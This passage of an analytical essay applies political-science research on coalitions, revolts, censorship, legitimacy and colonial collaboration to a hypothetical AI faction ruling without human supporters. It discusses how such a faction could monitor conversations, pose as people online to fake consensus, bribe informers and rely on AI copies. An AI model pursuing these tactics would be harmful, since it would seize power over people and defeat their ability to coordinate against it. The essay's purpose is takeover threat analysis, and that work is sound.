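*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security services. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contrasts such supporters, who can abandon or overthrow their leader, with automated armies and bureaucracies that would stay loyal. Whether machines can fully replace these people is an empirical question, but the model can be used to explore what would follow if they did.

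If the ruler in the earlier example, with $100 million and a selectorate of 100,000, cuts his coalition from 1,000 people to one, his bill hardly changes, falling from about $10.1 million to $10 million. The last supporter gets all of it, because a rival could offer that one person the whole treasury. Once the ruler replaces her too, the bill drops to nothing. The exact figures depend on the simplifications, but the logic is plausible. People a ruler cannot yet replace may do very well until shortly before he no longer needs anyone.

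*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, a human elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about human interests at all. The model makes less favourable assumptions about the rest of the population's bargaining power and losses in a conflict. Under these assumptions, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI cares a good deal about human interests, and it starts to depend on that care much earlier.

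In the selectorate model, a ruler who needs no supporters (W = 0) has no reason to provide public goods and keeps all the revenue. He also cannot be removed, because the model removes a ruler only if fewer than W members of his coalition choose him, and that number cannot be below zero. This security follows from the model's definitions, which leave out dangers that real rulers face. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) describes the challenger as someone who obeys the country's existing rules, which excludes foreign armies, saboteurs and rival AI systems.

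The model also takes revenue as given. If the ruler's income came from human work, people outside the coalition could reduce it by working less, even though they had no say in who ruled. The ruler would then want them healthy and reasonably willing to work. An AI faction with no humans in its winning coalition could still depend on human work in this way.

In the model, a ruler also loses power only if a rival assembles a coalition of his own, so supporters who walk out don't bring him down. This assumption may be tolerable for cabinet ministers, but it is a poor one for the engineers who keep a data centre running, because they could stop the machines without having anyone to put in charge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that if a rival did not need a full coalition, the ruler would recruit more supporters than he needed. An AI faction afraid of a walkout might similarly keep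 spare engineers on the payroll, which would make the whole group more expensive but each engineer easier to replace.

### AI copies and allies as a coalition

A faction without human supporters might still have AI supporters. It could run thousands of copies of one AI system as its soldiers and officials, or share power with systems from other developers. If these systems could desert the faction, W would not be zero, though no member of the coalition would be human. Arguments about how such a coalition would behave are mostly conjecture.

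The argument that copies would cause no trouble depends on what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call affinity, the value a supporter gets from having a particular leader in office, whether from friendship or shared ideology. They assume that affinity is very small, because a large enough affinity would secure support however little the leader paid. Copies that all wanted the same change in the world could have an affinity that large. A copy would gain nothing by deposing another that would use power exactly as it would, and a rival would struggle to bribe it with anything it valued more than their shared goal. The faction would still need its copies to work for it, but it would not have to pay for their loyalty.

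This depends on what the copies want. If each one wants resources or power for itself, copying the system creates more rivals for the same position. Copies could also diverge as they accumulated different memories, received different instructions or went through further training. The leading copy would then need a way to check on the others, much as a dictator does.

Similarity also brings a risk, because an argument or a hidden flaw that turned one copy against the ruler might turn all of them at once. In a human coalition, a rival may have to offer the general and the banker different inducements. Regimes with a single group of supporters have been found to be more fragile, which is loosely analogous, but the 10 per cent figure can't be carried over to machines.

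Allied systems with different goals are much more like the coalition in the theory. The leader might have to give them computing power in return for their support, and they would have to decide whether to trust it. If the leader could fill any post with a new copy of itself, an ally would have little chance of finding another place, so it might stay loyal. But the ally might just as easily conclude that the leader would soon replace it, and act against the leader first.

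Punishment may not work on AI agents as it does on people. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) warns authoritarian governments that they cannot meaningfully try or imprison AI agents, and that "machine loyalty" will not be loyalty in human terms. This gives a human dictator good reason to worry about an AI army, but it is a weaker objection to a coalition of AI copies, which could hold together because they wanted the same thing. An AI leader might also be able to retrain or delete an ally, and an ally that cared about its goals would have reason to avoid both.

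Even if the AI coalition needed constant attention, people outside it might not benefit. The leader would provide whatever its supporters valued, which might be power stations and chip factories rather than hospitals. Outsiders would gain more if the coalition split and one side needed their help to win.

People might also have allies inside the coalition. The mutualism model includes AI variants that share human interests to different degrees. Those that share them most monitor the others, which face sanctions. In the model, these sanctions extend the period in which people are better off than they were before AI. The period is longer still if monitoring doesn't get worse as the systems become more capable, but faster selection among the variants shortens it.

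## Why people obey rulers they do not support

The argument's third premise is that the people who do a ruler's work can withhold it together. They may fail to do this even when almost everyone dislikes the ruler, because each person would refuse only if enough others did. A tax clerk, for example, waits to see whether her colleagues will refuse while they wait to see what she does. Social scientists call this a coordination problem. General obedience and general refusal can both last once people expect them, and people's opinion of the ruler does not determine which one occurs.

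### How a revolt spreads or stops

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such choices by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. This threshold reflects everything she expects to gain or lose, so a timid radical and a bold moderate may have the same one.

A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be revolting before that person joins. If ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 revolts alone, the person with threshold 1 then joins, and so on until all ten are revolting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still revolts, but no one joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

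A group may do even less when its members are more eager to act. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models Revised* that people who badly want to act together may all wait for someone else to go first.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Average | Number who revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

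In general, let r(t) be the share of people in revolt at time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the revolt stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second row, it stops growing at 10 per cent because only 10 per cent of people have a threshold of 10 per cent or lower.

Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. Inferring opinion from behaviour is therefore risky. A large crowd would rarely have such a neat gap in its thresholds, but every revolt starts small, and at that stage one cautious person can matter a great deal.

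### Hidden opinions and the surprise of 1989

The ten people also don't know one another's thresholds, and under a harsh ruler they have good reason to hide them. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window without caring what it means, because leaving it out could get him into trouble. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this *preference falsification*, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. The greengrocer's sign protects him, but it also leads his neighbours to think the regime has one more supporter.

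In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and penalties for taking a side in public against the discomfort of lying about their views. As the opposition appears to grow, siding with it becomes more rewarding, and those who hate the government most change sides first. Kuran assumed that people ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. He also gave people different weights, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. This fits the earlier evidence that rulers depend on some people far more than on others.

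The model explains why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Three days before the Romanovs fell in 1917, the British ambassador to Russia reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious".

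Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe. People there had hidden their dislike of communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Once Gorbachev had made Soviet intervention unlikely, protest became less dangerous, and each success encouraged people in the next country. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, when many feared the security forces would shoot. The forces held their fire, and by the end of the month the crowds were several times larger. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, about three-quarters of the East Germans polled said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

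Fear may have mattered less than this account implies. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* used a representative survey of Leipzig's population from the autumn of 1990 to study why people had joined the protests. Political discontent made people more likely to join, especially if they thought they personally had some influence, but the repression they expected made no difference. The finding about influence also seems to conflict with Kuran's assumption that people ignore their own effect. But the respondents were recalling their feelings a year after the revolution had succeeded, and may have remembered being braver than they were. They may also have taken the size of the crowd as a sign of likely success more than of safety, in which case thresholds would still describe their behaviour.

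Because people hide their preferences, nobody can reliably tell a popular government from a hated one that looks popular. This explains the failed predictions, but it also makes the theory hard to test before a revolution happens, and better surveys might not fix that.

### Common knowledge and ceremonies

Even people who have stopped hiding their views from their friends may be unable to act together. Suppose somebody slips a leaflet calling for a walkout on Monday into every clerk's coat. Each clerk reads it but may think she alone received one. If a colleague reads it aloud in the canteen instead, each clerk hears it and sees the others hear it. The plan is now what *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) calls *common knowledge*. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The walkout may still fail, but not because any clerk thinks the others haven't heard about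 it.

Rulers can use the same mechanism to their own advantage. Chwe argues that people are more likely to support an authority when they expect others to support it, and that public ceremonies create the common knowledge this requires. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* gives the example of a presidential inauguration. Everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching too, and this matters more than what happens on the platform.

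Titles and oaths can matter even to people who find them ridiculous, because they help people predict whom others will obey. A clerk may think the new governor is an impostor, but when she sees the chief of police and the head of the treasury take the oath, she learns that they will probably obey the governor. They see her take it too, and learn the same about her. When two men claim the same office, a title from a recognised source can persuade officials that their colleagues will back the man who holds it, and few of them want to be on the losing side. European companies in eighteenth-century India sought Mughal titles partly for this reason.

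A compulsory ceremony is weak evidence of whether people like the ruler, but it does show that he can still make them attend. It can also expose opposition to him. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a large crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest to show support for him. People began to boo during the live broadcast, and viewers saw him stop speaking in confusion. He fled the capital the next day. The revolution had already begun with protests in the city of Timișoara, but the rally showed a national audience all at once that others were defying him.

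Rulers can have this kind of authority even if people don't see them as legitimate, as Hume's remark about presumed opinion implied. An AI faction might therefore want a human parliament to swear it in even if every member privately thought the oath was worthless.

### Making betrayal pay

A ruler can also let people know exactly what others think, and make it profitable to betray them. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, analyses this strategy, with the Zairean dictator Mobutu Sese Seko as one of its examples. In the paper's model, two groups must cooperate to remove a ruler who is robbing both. If one group proposes a revolt, the ruler promises to punish it and give the proceeds to the other group if that group refuses to join.

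In a simplified example of the threat, two groups, farmers and merchants, each earn 100 a year, and the ruler takes 60 from each. If both revolt, they keep everything from then on. Suppose the farmers propose a revolt to the merchants. The ruler announces that if the merchants refuse, he will give them all of the farmers' 100 this year and leave their own earnings alone. By refusing, the merchants would have 200 this year instead of 100, but in later years they would keep 40 a year instead of 100.

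If the merchants value a dollar next year at 50 cents today, losing 60 every year after this one costs them the equivalent of 60 now. The extra 100 is worth more, so they betray the farmers. The farmers foresee this and never propose the revolt. The merchants don't propose one either, because the ruler would make the farmers the same offer. Both groups go on losing 60 a year, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

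More patient merchants cost more to buy off. If they value next year's dollar at 90 cents, the future loss is worth 540 to them, and the ruler must find at least 440 more elsewhere. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore expected the strategy to work best for rulers who have oil revenue or foreign aid and whose subjects are short-sighted.

The merchants must also believe that the ruler will share the farmers' money with them as promised. Once they have refused to help the farmers, he would gain by keeping it all for himself, which is the commitment problem again. A ruler with a record of rewarding informers can overcome this problem more easily than a newcomer. An AI faction that had just seized power would have no such record, but it might be able to pay in advance.

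### What Chinese censors deleted

Governments can instead try to stop people from learning that others are about to act. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They drew a random sample of 127,283 posts from about 3.7 million written on 85 topics in the first half of 2011. They found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, identified the event behind each one, and compared the share of posts that censors deleted during a burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times.

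When the event involved a protest, a person who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had previously led to street protests, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policy and 4 points lower for other news. The censors also removed pornography and criticism of themselves, but they left up much harsh criticism of the government. On one local website, they deleted posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government also supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

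The posts about protests might have differed from the others in some way the researchers had missed, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts. Some supported the government and others attacked it, and some of each kind concerned a current event with potential for collective action. Writing about such an event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post favoured the government made no clear difference.

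King and colleagues argue that China's leadership tolerates criticism because it reveals which local officials are failing. This complicates Kuran's account, since open criticism should also show people how many others share their complaints. The censors apparently judged this tolerable as long as people did not learn that others were acting on those complaints. The studies cover China from 2011 to 2013 and could not measure how much people left unsaid for fear of arrest.

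Sixty-six of the 100 sites used automated filters to hold back at least some submissions for review, and the filters held back 40 per cent of all the experimental posts. But they relied on keywords and were bad at identifying posts about collective action. They were even slightly more likely to hold back posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it. Tens of thousands of people did the accurate selection by reading posts by hand, so the government needed a large staff to keep everybody else from coordinating.

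### An AI system in the conversation

Language models could do much of that reading. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples for a language model designed to flag sensitive content. The dataset's highest-priority subjects included pollution, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which have led to protests in China. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool that they said would find calls for protests on social media and pass them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not verify their description. Neither report shows that such a system has prevented a protest.

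An AI faction that could read most conversations might do more than delete posts. In the ten-person example, it could identify the second person and offer her a promotion, which would stop the revolt even if the other nine didn't change their minds. It could also divide a group by making each member a separate offer, which a human ruler would have needed many agents to do. But people who know that a machine is reading their messages will falsify their preferences there too. The faction would then share some of the Shah's ignorance, unless it could infer opinions from behaviour that people forget to disguise.

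An AI ruler could also keep people apart by posing as ordinary people in their online conversations. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025, and reported that users never voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the posts. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that coordinated groups of AI agents could fake a public consensus. A clerk who saw hundreds of contented colleagues online might conclude that nobody would join her in a strike. Even if she suspected that they were fake, she could no longer rely on a real colleague's online promise to strike, since that might be fake too. The Zurich experiment shows that AI accounts can pass unnoticed, but their effect on collective action remains a conjecture.

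The same technology could help people coordinate if the faction did not control it. For example, an AI assistant could collect secret promises to strike if 500 others did, and publish the names only when it had enough, so nobody would have to go first. People would need good reason to trust the assistant, because a fake one would give the faction a list of everyone willing to strike.

A faction would find it harder to isolate people who work side by side. Forty technicians at a power station can talk in the car park, and all of them can see whether the night shift has gone home. If the faction depends on their work to keep running, their refusal would also hurt it more than anyone else's. It could still try to set the shifts against each other, but it would have to pay enough to make betrayal attractive and check whether the people it paid were doing their jobs.

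## What legitimacy saves a ruler

A ruler who relies on bribes and threats has to pay inspectors to check that people do what he wants, and more inspectors to stop the first ones from taking bribes. If people believe he has a right to be obeyed, some of them will follow his orders when nobody is looking, and he can manage with a smaller staff. Perceived legitimacy therefore partly substitutes for enforcement, and its value to a ruler depends on what enforcement would cost him.

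### Why people pay taxes

The American political scientist Margaret Levi studied this substitution in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She assumed that rulers are predatory and want as much revenue as they can get, within limits set by their bargaining power, the cost of collecting taxes and their own impatience. Extracting every payment by force would use up much of the money, so a sensible ruler aims for what Levi called *quasi-voluntary compliance*, in which people choose to pay but the ruler punishes those he catches not paying. In her account, people choose to pay when they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay as well.

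Penalties deter people who might cheat and reassure honest merchants that others pay too.

One of Levi's cases compares medieval England with France. English kings were in a weaker position and had to make concessions to Parliament that French kings could avoid. But a tax that Parliament had agreed to was easier to collect, and in the long run the English crown gained. Parliament represented only a small part of the population, so this is much stronger evidence for the value of agreement among people with property than for the value of everyone's consent.

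A merchant who thought the king a usurper could also pay taxes quasi-voluntarily, as long as the king kept the roads safe and the neighbours paid. Levi, Sacks and Tyler argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* that when people believe in a government's right to rule, it can expect more of them to pay taxes and accept enlistment, and to give help that it would struggle to compel, such as work on community problems. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes a tax authority that starts with persuasion and education and becomes more intrusive only when these fail. If people regard the authority as legitimate, it seldom has to use its harshest powers, although taxpayers know that it has them.

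### An illustration with made-up numbers

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, can show how much a sense of duty might be worth. Suppose that a subject complies when

v + pF ≥ c

where v is the duty she feels to obey, p is the chance that the ruler detects disobedience, F is the penalty and c is what obeying costs her. Let c be 10 and F be 50. If she feels no duty (v = 0), she obeys only when the chance of detection is at least 20 per cent, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. If her felt duty is worth 8, the threat only has to cover the remaining 2, and a 4 per cent chance is enough.

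In this example, the ruler has a million such subjects. Full monitoring detects every violation and costs 100 per subject, and partial monitoring costs proportionally less.

| | v = 0 | v = 8 | Saving from legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection needed | 20% | 4% | |
| Cost if full monitoring is 100 a head | 20 million | 4 million | 16 million |
| Cost if full monitoring is 1 a head | 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

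Legitimacy cuts the bill by four-fifths in both cases, but when monitoring becomes a hundred times cheaper, the saving falls from 16 million to 160,000. A ruler who had to share power or revenue to win people's belief might pay up to the amount saved, but would be foolish to pay more.

In general, if v is at most c, the saving is Nmv/F, where N is the number of subjects, m is the cost of fully monitoring one of them, and F is the penalty. Harsher penalties therefore also reduce the value of legitimacy. Raising the penalty from 50 to 500 cuts the saving from 16 million to 1.6 million. Surveillance by AI systems could make legitimacy less valuable to a ruler even if people were as willing to grant it as before.

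The model assumes that the ruler can punish everyone he catches. Suppose instead that he can punish only 50,000 people. If half a million disobey, each runs at most a 10 per cent risk of punishment, which is too low to make people with no felt duty obey. The same risk is more than enough for people whose felt duty is worth 8. Even if all one million of them disobeyed at once, the risk would be 5 per cent and they would still do better to obey. Legitimacy can thus protect a ruler against the kind of mass refusal that succeeds because everybody expects it to. Cheaper cameras don't provide the same protection by themselves, because they help him identify offenders but don't increase the number he can punish.

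Another simplification is that v stays the same however much the ruler monitors, whereas Levi's account implies that it would change. Taxpayers who see cheats escape have less reason to pay, so some enforcement may sustain their willingness, and cheap monitoring could strengthen it. But enforcement can also weaken it. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports an experiment in which participants who learned that police had punished an act they approved of thought the police less legitimate and said they would be less willing to comply in future. An occupier who catches and punishes every medicine smuggler may therefore lose more than he gains if the population approves of the smuggling.

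### Tyler's Chicago study

This matters only if felt duty is strong enough to change what people do. The best-known evidence that it is comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). According to *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984, spoke to each for about 25 minutes, and questioned 804 of them again a year later. They asked what people thought of the police and courts and how far they obeyed everyday laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting. To study the effects of experience, Tyler used the 652 people in the first round and the 291 in the second who had dealt with the police or courts in person and had a stake in the result.

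He found that people's own moral standards and their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities explained their compliance better than fear of punishment did. Legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures. People judged fairness less by whether they had won than by such things as having a chance to state their case. Hamilton concluded that authorities who seem to make and apply rules fairly can keep people's support through hard times.

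The moral part of this finding would be of limited use to a conqueror. Most people who don't shoplift think that stealing is wrong, and they would presumably still think so under an occupation. He would need fewer police as a result, but he couldn't use this belief to make people obey new kinds of orders. A farmer who believes that theft is wrong may even be more reluctant to hand over his grain. Legitimacy is more useful because it extends to orders that people would not otherwise think right. Tyler's example was the Vietnam War, in which Americans who accepted the government's authority fought whether or not they thought the war was wise.

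Hamilton also cautioned that more than one causal model could fit the same data, and that the results from the repeated interviews, which used the smallest samples, most needed replication. She suspected that the theory might hold only in stable and prosperous democracies. Revolutionary leaders tend to complain about who gets what, and when food runs short, the freedom to complain may not keep people quiet for long.

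Later surveys mostly found the same associations. A 2025 review, *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research*, cites a study of New Yorkers in which the perceived legitimacy of the police influenced behaviour more than the risk of punishment did. It also cites a national American survey in which the risk had no influence. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler concludes that deterrence is costly and achieves very little.

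But these are mostly correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A law-abiding driver may find the police polite because she gives them no trouble. Nagin and Telep published a critical review of the question in 2017. Three years later, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, they still saw no good evidence that policies to make the police treat people more fairly would make people obey the law more. *The limits of procedural justice* reaches a similar conclusion about three decades of research.

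Randomised experiments have answered part of the criticism. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality* uses a trial with the Scottish police and several online experiments, and finds that encounters with the police affect people's view of police legitimacy by changing how fair they think the police are. However, Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford reported in 2015 that drivers in the Scottish trial were less satisfied when officers had instructions meant to make roadside stops fairer. Fair treatment may well produce legitimacy, but a ruler can't assume he knows how to make people feel fairly treated.

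In *The Work of Legitimacy*, the sociologists Eyal and Fu (2025) make a more basic objection. They think it is nearly circular to explain a belief that authority is rightful by a belief that it is fair. They also doubt that something as changeable as belief could keep a system of rule stable. These are reasonable objections to the explanation, but a changeable belief can still save a ruler money while it lasts.

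### Experiments on obedience

Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) point out in *Identifying legitimacy* that ordinary data can't easily show whether legitimacy itself makes people obey, because whatever makes an authority seem more legitimate usually also changes the practical incentives to obey it. In a laboratory, researchers can hold those incentives fixed.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a game in pairs drawn from groups of four. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10, so a player always earned more by defecting. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would reduce the 60 to 48. In some groups,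 the votes did not count, and a computer imposed or withheld the fine at random. The players then learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had counted.

People who vote for a fine may simply be more cooperative, so the researchers compared only players who had voted the same way. In the first round after the vote, the shares who cooperated under the fine were:

| How the player had voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
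|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

The rule and the penalty were identical in both columns, but choosing the rule made a large difference to those who wanted it. It made no difference at first to those who had voted against it, though only 17 of them were in groups that chose the fine. For a ruler, this suggests that a vote makes supporters more reliable but doesn't immediately win over opponents.

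The vote may also have worked more by changing what players expected of each other than by creating a sense of duty. Even with the fine, a player could expect to earn more by cooperating only if she thought her partner was at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the information the vote gave players did not explain its effect. But voting for a rule together may still make obedience the obvious thing to expect, much as a public oath does.

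*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* combined experiments and field data on 1,541 farmers from 50 Ugandan communities. Farmers contributed more to a common fund when they had elected the leader who could punish them than when a lottery had picked the leader.

Legitimacy can also make it easier to catch people, because neighbours and witnesses help an authority they respect. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) describes a game in which an "authority" chose one "citizen" to punish after everyone had decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The other citizens could then help or hinder the punishment. When they could see clearly what the authority was doing, they were more willing to help one who earned a fixed salary than one who kept the fines, even after the researchers accounted for the citizens' own financial interests. Greater secrecy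 reduced support for the salaried authority but not for the one who kept the fines, who presumably had less goodwill to lose. An AI faction could easily copy the fixed salary, but it would find it harder to persuade people that the ruler collecting the fines did not also profit from them.

Some obedience doesn't depend on the ruler's right to rule. For *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 people. They asked participants to move a circle across a screen and told them that the rule was to wait at a red light. Between 55 and 70 per cent waited, even though waiting cost them about half their money, nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt nobody.

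In a later version, jumping the light also cancelled a donation to the Red Cross, and 61 per cent waited. When jumping also carried a 10 per cent chance of losing all the money, 62 per cent waited, and when the chance was 90 per cent, 78 per cent did. The weaker threat should have persuaded anyone whose sense of duty almost outweighed the cost of waiting, but the share who waited barely rose. Columbus, Feld and colleagues, in *Institutional rules and biased rule enforcement*, similarly found in an experiment with 1,254 people that stating a rule affected contributions to a common fund more than enforcing it did.

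A newly installed ruler might get some of this obedience just by being the one who issues the rules, but he shouldn't count on too much of it. The participants had signed up for a harmless task with small stakes, and many followed the example of others. In another experiment by Gächter and colleagues, 77 per cent waited at the light when they saw nobody else, but only 55 per cent did after watching six people jump it.

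### Work that nobody can check

In the cases so far, the ruler can see a violation if he looks. But he also wants things he can't recognise by looking, such as effort, initiative and honest advice. A technician at a power station can be at her desk on time, follow every instruction and decide not to mention that a turbine sounds wrong.

Workers can do a lot of damage this way. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency, wrote a manual of simple sabotage for people in enemy territory. Besides ruining machinery, it recommended working slowly, insisting on proper channels and arguing over the wording of documents. Much of this looks like ordinary incompetence. The manual doesn't prove that the methods worked, but they will seem plausible to most people who have worked in a large office.

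Cheap monitoring does little about such behaviour, because what the ruler sees is hard to interpret. Suppose, in another made-up example, that a turbine fails in 5 per cent of months when the technician takes care and in 8 per cent when she doesn't, and that taking care costs her 10 a month. The ruler can't observe care, so he punishes her for every failure. Carelessness raises her risk of punishment by only 3 percentage points, so a technician with no sense of duty will take care only if the penalty is at least 333. She then expects to lose almost 17 a month for failures that are not her fault, which is more than the care itself costs. That gives her a strong reason to leave or to hide the next failure. If her sense of duty makes taking care worth 8 a month to her, a penalty of 67 is enough, and she expects to lose only about 3 a month.

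Watching her all day with a camera does not by itself change the 5 and 8 per cent figures. The camera helps only if the ruler can use it to tell careful work from careless work, which requires understanding the job about as well as she does.

A ruler who rewards what he can measure may make things worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. Reports are particularly vulnerable because a frightened official can invent good news to satisfy his superiors. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was nearer 200 million, and the state took grain from villages that had none to spare. Many of those officials believed in the regime, so legitimacy doesn't guarantee honest information either.

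Eyal and Fu argue that a rule never fully states what counts as following it, and that adding more rules gives junior officials more discretion because the rules start to contradict one another. The staff have to interpret orders, grant exemptions and explain them in a way that people will accept. Eyal and Fu think legitimacy consists of this work. If they are right, a ruler's legitimacy depends on the sort of judgement he is least able to supervise.

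There is little evidence that legitimacy reliably produces the effort that force can't. *The Democracy Effect* reanalysed the Brown University data and confirmed that voting for the rule increased cooperation. It found no such effect in a second experiment, in which people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This is only one experiment, but it supports the suspicion that the vote did more to help people coordinate than to make them conscientious.

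The evidence for ordinary good treatment is better. *Fairness and motivation*, a review of research on work, reports that high wages can lead workers to put in more effort than an employer could enforce, and that many workers react badly to controls. A ruler who needs careful work from forty technicians might therefore get it by paying them well and leaving them alone, whatever they think of his right to rule.

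A ruler can also rearrange the work so that less of it is hidden from him. If two technicians inspect the same turbine without speaking to each other, he can compare their reports, and an AI faction that understood turbines could make many such comparisons at once. This would expose a good deal of slacking and lying. It would help less with a danger that neither technician was told to look for, because he would still need one of them to care enough to speak up.

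## How conquerors ruled through local elites

A conqueror has even more trouble than an ordinary employer checking the work done for him. He may not speak the language or know which villages can afford the tax, and he rarely has enough people of his own to find out. Most conquerors have therefore made deals with people who already had authority in the conquered society. This often let a few thousand foreigners govern millions of people, usually without their consent.

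### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that European empires depended on local elites at every stage. Most earlier theories had explained imperialism by events in Europe. Robinson asked how a handful of governors had controlled large societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues concede in *Cooperation and Empire* that his answer was partly a truism, but most historians before him had ignored it.

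He thought that colonial rule rested on bargains. A local ruler or notable supplied taxes, labour, soldiers and information, and kept his people from rebelling. In return, he might get a salary, a secure title, a share of trade or troops to use against his rivals. These bargains cost the Europeans much less than doing the work themselves.

The broker also had to keep the loyalty of his followers. Suppose a district officer asks a chief for fifty men to build a road. The chief can probably find them among families that owe him favours. If the officer asks for five hundred at harvest time, the chief has to refuse or use force, and if he uses force too often, he loses the standing that made him useful to the officer. The Europeans could therefore get only what their partners could deliver without losing that standing. To get more, they had to send their own officials and soldiers.

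Rulers constantly had to renew these bargains. Chiefs died, trade made new families rich, and colonial schools produced lawyers and clerks who wanted government posts. A governor who favoured one group pushed its rivals into opposition, so he had to keep redistributing offices to stop the excluded groups from uniting. War could also force rulers to offer more for cooperation. Reinhard (2020), in *Agency, Cooperation, and Oligarchy*, reports that 2.5 million Indians served Britain in the Second World War. In 1942, Britain offered India self-government after the war to win over its political parties, but the largest, the Indian National Congress, refused.

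In Robinson's view, empires ended when they ran out of collaborators. Nationalist parties united the groups that colonial governments had excluded, until officials could no longer find partners on terms they would accept. Bührer and colleagues add that colonial states had weakened themselves by replacing chiefs with bureaucracies, which lost touch with the population.

This explanation fits British India better than the Portuguese colonies. In the early 1970s, Africans still made up more than a third of the troops fighting for Portugal in Africa. Portugal left because its own officers, tired of the wars, overthrew the government in Lisbon in 1974. The explanation also risks circularity, since people desert a government they expect to leave. And some colonial powers left early to keep their partners. Wasserman, in *The Politics of Consensual Decolonization*, quotes the anticolonial writer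 Frantz Fanon, who thought the colonial powers were hurrying to "capture the vanguard" of the liberation movements before another war like Algeria's broke out.

### Objections to the theory and to the word

Robinson used "collaboration" as a neutral term, but French and German readers associate it with service to the Nazis, and in former colonies it suggests treason. Digeser (2021), in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*, notes that people also use the word for a partnership they value. Reinhard prefers "cooperation" because he thinks nobody could betray a nation that did not yet exist. People were loyal to their families and local groups, and used the Europeans to advance the interests of those groups. Malinche, an enslaved woman who became Cortés's interpreter and adviser, is now a symbol of treachery in Mexico, but according to Reinhard nobody called her a traitor before the nineteenth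 century.

Bührer and colleagues point out that the word "cooperation" has the opposite fault, because it makes exploitation sound like a joint project. When local people stopped cooperating, the colonial state usually tried to force them. Colonial agents also collected statements of consent from local leaders to impress rival powers and their own governments. They often got these statements by coercion, so a signed treaty is weak evidence that anyone agreed to be ruled.

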